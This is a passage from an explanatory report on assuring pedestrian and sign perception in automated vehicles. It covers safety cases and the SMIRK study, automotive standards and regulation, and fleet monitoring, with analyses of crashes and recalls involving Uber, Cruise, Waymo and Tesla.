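The team proves that this keeps the car safe under several assumptions. The controller must be safe when perception is perfect, and the software must conform to the contract in the environments that experts have listed. The measure of risk must also be valid, meaning that any action safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

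The tests of the method used the CARLA simulator and covered lane keeping and following another vehicle, with three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. Without correction, the car finished safely in all 9 clear-weather scenarios and in none of the 45 with rain or fog. With correction, it finished 33 of those 45 safely, or 73%. On average, these runs took 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. The result depended strongly on the controller, with 6, 12 and 15 safe finishes out of 15 for the three controllers.

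Miao and colleagues could not calculate the set of possible states exactly, so they trained a network on about 5,000 examples to estimate it. The estimate contained the true state in 91.2% of test cases. The proof holds only if the estimate always contains the true state, so it does not guarantee safety for the system they tested. The team attributes the 12 remaining failures to estimates that left out the true state.

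Extending the method to missed pedestrians would be difficult, because a missed pedestrian produces the same output as an empty road. When only the distance is wrong, the car still detects that something is ahead. If the contract allowed the detector to miss someone 15 metres away, the possible states in every frame without a detection would include a pedestrian at that distance. A car that always acted on the riskiest state would then have to slow down on every empty street.

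## Building and judging the safety case

A test result, a defence or a runtime monitor supports the decision to sell a car only if someone can state which hazard it addresses and how much of that hazard remains. The safety case records this reasoning. Even for a small system, the safety case can contain dozens of documents, but an assessor who knows how the parts should connect can find weak points without repeating the tests.

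### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians on rural roads in daylight". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence and any assumptions to the claim.

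Suppose the evidence for that claim is a report that the detector missed 3% of pedestrians in a set of test images. The safety case can fail even if the report is accurate, because the argument must also show that the images resemble rural roads, that the misses do not cluster in one encounter, and that the rest of the car reacts in time.

Many engineers draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The top box holds the main claim, lower boxes divide it into smaller claims, and the lowest boxes point to evidence. Side boxes record the context, assumptions and justifications. A safety case pattern is a tree with blanks that a team fills in for its own system.

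### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for assuring machine-learning components. The method has six stages, each of which ends with a filled-in argument pattern. Teams return to earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem.

1. **Scope.** The team decides which of the car's safety requirements the network must help to meet. A second sensor or an attentive driver can reduce the network's share. The argument assumes that the requirements for the whole car are correct, which needs its own safety case.
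2. **Requirements.** The team turns that share into measurable limits on performance and robustness. The limits should reflect harm, since reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than reading it as 70. To check the limits, the team can simulate a component that only just meets them and see whether the car stays safe.
3. **Data.** The team states what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. For 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of concealment, there are 16,856 combinations. The team has to identify the empty ones and explain why they do not matter.
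4. **Model learning.** Developers train several candidate networks, record the reasons for their choices, and select one with the internal test data.
5. **Verification.** People who are independent of the developers check every requirement on data the developers have never seen. They look for realistic scenes that break the network. The more critical the network, the more independent they should be, up to working for a separate organisation.
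6. **Deployment.** The team installs the network in the car's software, tests the whole system in realistic scenarios, and lists the wrong outputs it expects and how the system will handle them.

AMLAS does not specify an acceptable miss rate. It also focuses on networks that learn from labelled data before release and do not change afterwards, so it suits a pedestrian detector better than a driving model that takes spoken commands.

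### SMIRK's operating conditions and data

Borg and colleagues applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK and published the safety case with its software and data. They believe this is its first complete application by people other than its creators. AMLAS requires 34 documents and other artefacts, even for a system that only brakes for one pedestrian on an empty simulated road.

SMIRK's ODD is narrower than its main limits suggest. It covers only scenes where the sun is overhead, the headlights are off and the sensors are clean. The pedestrian is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Pedestrians are also limited to the figures in the simulator's catalogue, in which all the children are boys and all the road workers are men.

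The team gave each of eight figures the same 616 scripted walks. It trained the network on a casually dressed man, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in business clothes. Two other figures appeared only in the internal test data. The verification data contained a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Each set also used different geometric shapes, such as cones and cubes, as objects that should not trigger braking.

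This split prevents the network from passing by memorising a figure. A separate company in the project, which took no part in development, ran the verification. But the 208,884 verification images show only three human figures on 1,848 walks through the same green fields. The images are good evidence of how the network performs on those three figures, but they show very little about how performance varies between people.

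### SMIRK's requirements and results

The table gives the results on the verification data for SMIRK's YOLOv5 detector, alone and with the anomaly detector that screens out unfamiliar objects.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
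| False boxes per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the first two rows are slightly off because the team divided by all images, including some with no pedestrian. Counting only pedestrians, the complete component found 98% of those within 80 metres and missed 3.4% of those within 50 metres. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm. The network ran faster than the required ten frames a second.

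Borg and colleagues report that the detector alone produces too many false boxes and that the complete component meets every requirement, but the last row contradicts the second claim. The written requirement allows at most 1% of five-frame sequences to have more than one miss. In the results section, they instead compare the measured 2.3% with a limit of 3%, without explaining the change. Neither version meets the requirements as written, because the detector alone fails on false boxes and the complete component fails on repeated misses.

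### The construction worker

The anomaly detector removed most of the false boxes but also rejected real people. It added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car. Of these, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the woman.

Each figure appears within 50 metres in about 29,000 images, so the complete component missed the worker in about 9% of the worker's images. This exceeds the 7% limit, which the component meets only on average across all three figures. It probably missed the worker this often because none of the three training figures wore work clothes. SMIRK must also meet a separate requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

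The team examined children most closely because the detector performed worst on them. Most of the children it missed were more than 80 metres away, outside the range of the requirements. Within 80 metres, the complete component missed the child in 294 images, or 0.6%. The published analysis does not discuss the worker separately.

Once SMIRK rejects an object, it permanently treats that object as an anomaly, so a wrong rejection can last for the whole approach. The car still braked in all eight whole-system runs with the worker, four of which used slightly varied speeds and distances. By the zero-failure formula, eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%.

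In the 25 main pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK braked as soon as the radar predicted a collision within four seconds, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which had barely slowed when it hit them. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before hitting them. Both runs count as passes because the requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent, not to prevent every collision.

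Borg and colleagues say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They have not analysed how the safety case would apply on real roads, and they gave every pedestrian the same radar signature. They make no claim about attacks. Their industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who contributed what, which it accepts as a threat to the study's validity. This omission would be a serious defect in a safety case for a car on sale.

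### How the standards divide the work

Five documents cover different parts of the problem. The last column gives a cause that each document would lead engineers to look for if a car failed to brake for a pedestrian.

| Document | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A memory chip corrupts the camera image |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Functions that work as designed but not well enough | The detector cannot find people in dark clothes at night |
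| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components | The training data contain too few people in dark clothes |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity | An intruder replaces the network through a software update |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | The safety case for a product that drives without human supervision | Each team assumed that another had tested night driving |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people could prevent it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and the lowest rates of hardware failure. For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure, the level is B if nearly all drivers could prevent the harm and D if hardly anyone could. The level for missing a pedestrian could therefore rise from B to D when a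 manufacturer removes the driver. Even a level D development process does not show how often a network misses people without any hardware or software fault.

ISO 21448 addresses that gap with an iterative process. Engineers analyse how the function could cause harm, identify the conditions that trigger it, and change the design if the risk is too high. They verify the car in known hazardous scenarios, then validate it by searching for unknown ones. The rest of the safety case has to justify ending that search.

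ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the data, training and evaluation of AI components, so it overlaps with AMLAS. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which needs less international agreement than a full ISO standard. Neither it nor ISO 21448 sets a universal maximum miss rate for pedestrians.

UL 4600 requires a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and an independent assessment of that case. It lists many topics that the case must either cover or justify omitting. It too leaves the manufacturer to set the pass criteria, so "conforms to UL 4600" describes the quality of the case, not a measured level of safety.

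### Why adversarial patches fall between safety and security

ISO 21448 covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee but excludes deliberate attacks. Borg and colleagues therefore gave security a low priority, set no requirement for it and ran no adversarial tests. This is consistent with the standard, and they say so. But a reader who sees only "all requirements met" could easily assume that the tests included printed adversarial patterns.

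AMLAS has a similar gap. Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as good performance on inputs that differ from the training data but are similar to it, and their examples are flooded roads and sensor failures. A pattern computed to defeat the network fits this definition poorly.

A security team working to ISO/SAE 21434 lists what needs protection, how an attacker could damage it, how serious the result would be and how feasible the attack is. In practice, such teams often start with networks, software updates and cryptographic keys. Putting a sticker on a stop sign involves none of these, because the attacker never connects to the car and every message inside it is authentic.

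The standard's method still works if the team lists correct perception as something to protect. Teams often rate an attack's feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. Making the two patterns that hid a stop sign from car C2 took expertise and computing time, but no inside knowledge of the car or access to it, and little equipment beyond a printer. A team assessing C2 should therefore rate the attack as feasible.

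AMLAS also provides a way to include the result in the safety case. Hawkins and colleagues treat a security requirement as a safety requirement if it affects how dangerous the network's output can be. A requirement against patterns that hide pedestrians from the network clearly meets that condition. The manufacturer could write: "No printed pattern of up to 40 by 40 cm on a person's clothing shall prevent the car from braking in time, within the ODD."

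No test can prove that claim for an undefended network. The safety case should therefore claim only that a named team, with full knowledge of the network and its defences, searched for a stated time and found no pattern that worked. It should also name the person responsible for repeating the search, because otherwise the safety and security teams could each assume the other will do it.

### Who has to see the case

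Whether anyone outside the company reads the safety case depends on where the manufacturer sells the car. Under type approval, which Japan and most of Europe use, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

**United Nations.** A UN vehicle regulation applies in countries that have joined a 1958 agreement and adopted that regulation. Regulation 157 has covered automated lane keeping since 2021. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a draft regulation on automated driving systems in general and sent it for a vote in June. The draft calls for a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of cars in use. The agreement gives countries six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation, so even if adopted in June, this one could not have been in force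 in December 2026.

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer submits its safety analysis, and the authority audits the safety management system and has the vehicle tested. As adopted in 2022, the regulation covered only small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of a type per year.

The duties for high-risk systems in the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) do not apply directly to AI covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules. A carmaker therefore cannot replace type approval with an assessment under the AI Act.

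**United Kingdom.** Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act's safety principles must aim to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and a named company must take responsibility for how the car drives. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. As of December 2026, the Act establishes the general requirements, but companies cannot yet use the full scheme to bring a car to market.

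In the United States, manufacturers certify that their cars meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve cars before sale. It can test them afterwards, investigate defects and require recalls. The federal standards include tests of pedestrian braking (FMVSS 127) but no limit on how often a driverless car's network may miss a person. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars. Federal law does not require manufacturers to follow standards such as UL 4600, so a car can go on the road before any federal official has read its safety case.

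### Argument patterns for cars that take instructions

If a driving model accepts spoken or written commands, a passenger can tell the car to do something dangerous, which is a hazard SMIRK does not have. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two argument patterns, one to support the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one to support the claim that it accepts safe ones. The safety case needs both, because a car that refused every command would satisfy the first claim but could not complete a trip.

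Yu and colleagues tried the patterns on the driving program Simlingo in the CARLA simulator. They listed nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection, and asked what could go wrong in each if the car followed a dangerous instruction. They also added "safe events", which an ordinary hazard analysis leaves out, to describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. An instruction to reverse, for example, may be safe on an empty driveway but fatal if a child is behind the car. They used both lists to fill in the patterns.

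The result is a structure for an argument, not evidence that Simlingo is safe. The paper does not report how often the program rejects dangerous commands or accepts safe ones. It leaves adversarial language and conflicts between different inputs to future work.

The patterns also cover only what the user says. In the experiment by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, Simlingo stopped because of pictures on pedestrians' shirts, with no dangerous instruction involved. Neither pattern would cover a billboard reading "TURN RIGHT". A safety case for such a car needs a third claim, that text and pictures in the scene change the car's plan only when they are signs that apply to it.

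The model may also change after the assessment. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products depend on a language model from another company, which may update it in ways the product owner cannot control. A carmaker that builds on such a model needs either a fixed version or a contract that prevents any change until the carmaker has repeated the tests.

### The objection that safety cases invite confirmation bias

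Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. They notice results that support the claim and explain away the others. She would rather engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the danger. He blamed, among other things, a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. He found that this assumption had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

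Defenders reply that the bias comes from the people, not the format, and that an explicit argument gives critics something specific to criticize. One way to build this criticism into the work is to have reviewers write down reasons why each claim might be false, which engineers call defeaters. The team then has to refute each defeater with evidence or leave it in the case as an open doubt. For SMIRK's claim about appearance, a defeater could be that the anomaly detector rejects people whose clothes are absent from the training data.

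SMIRK gives some support to both sides. A separate company checked the results and concluded that the component met all its requirements, although the published counts suggest otherwise for repeated misses and for the construction worker. However, an outsider can find these problems only because Borg and colleagues published their requirements and counts in full instead of writing a confidential summary.

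The reply is therefore convincing only if someone with the time, data and authority to reject the case tries to refute it. Yu and colleagues' procedure searches the system's documents for suitable evidence for each claim at the bottom of the tree, but it has no explicit step for finding evidence against the claim.

### Questions for a reviewer

1. **Which difficult conditions does the ODD exclude, and what does the car do when it meets them?** A manufacturer can make almost any detector pass by excluding night, rain and crowds. The case fails if customers will drive in those conditions and the car neither recognises them nor hands over safely. Ask what share of expected driving falls outside the ODD.
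2. **Where does each limit come from?** SMIRK took its 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance. A limit without a link to a tolerable collision rate can be met by an unsafe car.
3. **Did the testers use the limit in the specification?** Compare the two documents line by line. A limit that changes from 1% to 3% between them can turn a failure into a pass.
4. **How do the test data differ from the training data?** Images from the same drives, cities or simulator make a network look better than it is. Ask for results from new places, people and seasons, and for the number of separate encounters.
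5. **What supports each claim of independence?** If camera and radar each miss 1 pedestrian in 100, multiplying gives 1 in 10,000. But if heavy rain defeats both in 1 encounter in 200, the true rate is at least 50 times higher. Ask for the joint failures that testers actually counted.
6. **Do the results come from the complete system, and which group does worst in it?** A filter added late can undo earlier results for one kind of person, as it did for the construction worker.
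7. **Has an attacker who knew about the defences tried to defeat them?** Patterns that ignore a filter show little about an attacker who studies it. Ask how long the search took, how many patterns the team tried, and whether a larger patch eventually succeeded.
8. **Which assumptions rely on another document?** The AMLAS argument takes the whole car's requirements as correct. Ask to see the document that justifies them, and check that it covers the same software version and ODD.
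9. **What result would make the manufacturer withdraw the claim?** If nobody can name one, the tests could not have changed the decision. A useful answer gives a number, the person who monitors it and what that person may do, such as restricting the ODD or taking the cars off the road.

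## Watching deployed vehicles and correcting the safety case

Even if a manufacturer has specified what result would make it withdraw a safety claim, it still has to notice that result on the road. Crashes are easy to notice, but most perception errors do not cause one, because the pedestrian steps back or a later frame corrects the error. A manufacturer that studies only crashes will usually learn of a fault after it has hurt someone.

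### What to record

To find out why a car did something, engineers must be able to rerun the drive. For each event, the car should save the raw sensor data for perhaps half a minute before and after, every box the detector produced (including those below the confidence threshold), the tracker's history for each object, the predicted paths, and the plan the car chose. It should also save the software and map versions and, if someone advised the car remotely, the exact question, the images that person saw, the answer, and the time of each.

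A car cannot store all this for every mile, so it saves the data when something triggers a recording, such as hard braking, a disagreement between sensors or a request for remote help. If every sensor misses a pedestrian, nothing triggers a recording, so the developer should also save random stretches of ordinary driving and have people, or a slower and more accurate network, search them for missed pedestrians. The developer also has to count encounters, because twelve failures in 200 encounters call for a very different response from twelve in 200,000.

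Outsiders find some failures before the company does. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station aired a video of a Waymo driverless taxi passing a stopped school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo came under investigation the following month. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA sought to identify similar incidents, which a company can list only if it has kept searchable records.

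### Tracing a crash to its causes: Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, reconstructed the software's output in its 2019 report.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
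|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors first detected the woman about 110 metres away, so a test that counted any detection as a success would have given the system a nearly perfect score. But each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions and could not use her past movement to predict her path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

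She was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact. With the half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking used earlier, a car at 45 mph stops in about 39 metres. The software detected the danger at 1.2 seconds, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph. Braking during that second would have lowered the impact speed to about 17 mph if the brakes had acted at once, or 31 mph after a half-second delay.

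Engineers can separate such causes by rerunning the recorded drive and correcting one stage at a time. They first give the prediction software the object's true type and position at every moment. If the simulated car then brakes in time, the perception error contributed to the crash. If it doesn't, they also supply the object's true path. If the car still doesn't brake in time, it has a planning fault. In Tempe, labeling the pedestrian correctly might not have prevented the crash, because the software did not account for pedestrians at that spot.

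Often more than one correction would have prevented a crash. In the Uber crash, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also faulted Uber's safety management. Correcting only the operator's inattention would have left the discarded tracking history and the one-second wait in the software.

### After the first impact: Cruise, 2023

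On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the data for a report that Cruise published in January 2024. The software had classed the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to side impacts by moving the car out of traffic. One of the car's side cameras captured the woman's legs, and the software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them, so the planner had no information that she was there.

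A test set of upright pedestrians ahead of the car would not have revealed this. Cruise needed a requirement for how the car behaves in the seconds after a collision, such as staying still until it has located the person. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and estimated that, without the software change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few developers would see such an event in testing before release, so the requirement has to come from the hazard analysis.

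The case also shows why regulators need the complete recording. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within the month, and in 2024 the company accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

### Why Waymo's cars passed school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. Every state requires drivers to stop for these signals. By 5 December 2025, Austin's school district had counted 20 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's had counted six, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In one of the Austin cases, a student was still in the road.

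Waymo's recall report for 3,067 vehicles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the problem to cars setting off too early after they had stopped or begun to stop, rather than to a failure to detect the stop arm. Waymo had programmed the cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include school buses. While yielding to a bus, the software calculated that the car might be in the bus's way and then, in the report's words, "reasoned that it should proceed".

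The existing rule about obstruction caused problems only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The first known case came on 22 September, soon after most of the fleet had received the release. Waymo found the case through its own monitoring, traced the cause in October, and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Both the old release and the faulty one could have passed a test that checked only whether the network recognised stop arms.

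Tanya Topka, director of the NHTSA office that investigates defects, asked Waymo whether it had a fix and would recall the cars to apply it. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) later quoted Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the updates had made the cars "better than human drivers" around school buses. He gave no number of encounters to support this. CBS News had already quoted an Austin official who said that the twentieth citation came after the fix.

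The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a later case with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading students and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

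The software's uncertainty was high enough to trigger a request to a remote worker, so perception may have contributed, but the car had already responded correctly before it received the wrong answer. A safety case that relies on remote workers needs to include their error rate, measured with the same images and time pressure as in service. It should also specify what the car does when an answer contradicts its sensors. For example, the car could stay where it is until a second person confirms that it may pass a bus.

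Five human drivers passed the same bus in the January case, so "better than human drivers" may be a weak target for this task.

### Judging whether the fix worked

NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to check whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo told Reuters that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour around buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

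The fix may have reduced the incident rate even though "most" incidents came after it, because the period after it was longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and roughly 38 school weeks followed before the query. If the fleet passed the same number of buses every week, the fix could have cut the weekly rate by up to three quarters and most incidents would still have come after it. If the incidents ended in early March, the later period was only about 15 weeks, and the fix could have cut the rate by at most about 40%.

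These figures are rough because the fleet changed in size and schools had holidays. Incidents can also go uncited, since a citation requires a camera or witness and someone who follows up. To settle the question, NHTSA needs the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period and the cause of each failure. A second cause, such as wrong answers from remote assistance, could keep the total high even if the first fault were gone.

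### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, based on its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The NTSB's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) confirm the 17 mph and the braking, but give no impact speed. According to the NTSB, five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane, and the girl got out of the fifth, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV ahead. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) earlier described her as running from behind a double-parked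 SUV.

Waymo's comparison depends on a small difference in reaction time. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. If the human brakes equally hard, the model implies that the human would start braking about 0.3 seconds later. That is plausible, but the model also sets the human's approach speed at 17 mph. A careful driver who saw children leaving a queue of cars might have been going more slowly.

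A slightly lower speed could have mattered a great deal. For the same braking force over the same distance, the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds is constant:

17² − 6² = 253, whereas 15² = 225

By this calculation, a car that started braking at the same place from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. The calculation does not account for the fact that she would have been in a different position by the time a slower car arrived. The collision happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal.

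NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove cautiously enough for the place and time. If Waymo's account is right, the detector worked, and assessors should reopen the part of the safety case that sets speeds near parked or queuing cars outside schools, rather than the part that covers pedestrian detection.

### Two fixes for roadworks

Waymo's cars also drove into closed sections of freeway. In April 2026, six drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars receive information about closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the amended report for the recall of 3,871 vehicles, gives this chronology.

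The report gives two causes, which may occur together. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, which is a perception fault, or it gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, which is a planning fault. A similar planning fault led to another recall in May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how cars on faster roads detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down instead of stopping.

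The clusters of five and seven cars matter for the statistics because failures within a fleet are not independent. Every car runs nearly the same software, so one unusual road layout can cause all the cars that reach it that night to fail, whereas human drivers would not all make the same mistake. A developer should therefore warn the rest of the fleet about the location after the first failure, without waiting for engineers to find the cause.

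Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets, and continued testing with people behind the wheel.

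Waymo says the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. The California DMV still barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways because the incidents had recurred after the company's corrective actions. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the restriction stays until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

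### Tesla in poor visibility and school zones

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns a runtime monitor in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system. The agency is examining whether the software recognises when glare, dust or something else in the air has degraded the camera image, and whether it warns the driver properly. In March 2026, after nine crashes, one of them fatal, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last step before it either closes a case or seeks a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) gives the scope in October as an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

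In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, according to a Chinese repost of a report by the news site Electrek. One request covers everything related to an internal document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". Tesla announced in 2021 that it would remove forward radar from some models. The title doesn't show what the document found, but if Tesla's engineers had recorded conditions in which cameras alone were not enough, a sound safety case would have had to address that evidence.

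In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure marked with cones and flares in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active. The flashing lights recall the PaniCar experiments, but without the car's logs nobody can tell whether the detector missed the patrol car, the planner failed to respond to it or a person was steering.

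The petition in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) alleges that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in school zones, and its evidence includes three links to videos. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition. The review covers about 1,000 vehicles and no reported crashes. Even if the videos show speeding, the vehicle could have missed a sign, read the sign correctly but wrongly judged the zone inactive, or used a planner that allows a few miles an hour over the limit.

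### Rates of pedestrian injury

These cases show how cars fail but not how often they injure people. According to NPR, Waymo says its cars have had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates. NPR adds that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the broader claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

The exposure and comparison group are clearest in a 2025 study by Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covered 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The comparison group was human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, and the researchers raised the human crash counts to allow for injuries not reported to the police. The study found 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes for Waymo's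 vehicles than for the comparison group.

That is strong evidence of a real difference, though its size is less certain because the counts are small. In an invented example, human drivers would have had 40 such crashes over the same distance, and the driverless cars had 3. The reduction is about 92%, but with only 3 events the 95% range runs from about 78% to 98%. The allowance for unreported crashes adds uncertainty, and Waymo employees chose the method.

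The rate also barely reflects the faults in the recalls. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the rate, even if a child was in the road a moment earlier. The study covered driving on surface streets, so the rate also captures little of the risk to freeway construction workers. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is a less demanding standard than matching the careful and competent driver described in British law.

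The comparison suits a driverless fleet better than a supervised one. When a driver corrects the software's mistakes, the crash rate measures their combined performance, so a low rate could come from a good detector or an attentive driver. To measure the detector alone, the developer would have to record every time the driver braked for a pedestrian before the software did.

### Attacks that might go unrecorded

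None of the incidents in the recalls and investigations above was attributed to an adversarial patch, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious patch attack on a car in traffic. People have interfered with driverless cars by simpler means, as when activists in San Francisco immobilised them in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that patch attacks do not happen. If a patch successfully hides a sign from the detector, the sign never appears in the car's log, and the car may save no images unless it crashes. An attacker can remove a sticker before anyone inspects the sign. If the car has a driver, the police would probably record a missed stop sign as the driver's error.

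A fleet can search for such attacks because many cars pass the same sign. If 200 cars read a stop sign correctly in one week and the next 20 all miss it, something there has changed. The operator can send someone to photograph the sign, then test the detector on the sign as found, with a plain patch in place of any sticker, and after cleaning. Comparing the results would distinguish a computed pattern from dirt, fading or a branch. A pedestrian's clothing has no such record of earlier readings, so the saved images must show the garment clearly enough for engineers to reproduce it.

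### How an update makes old evidence invalid

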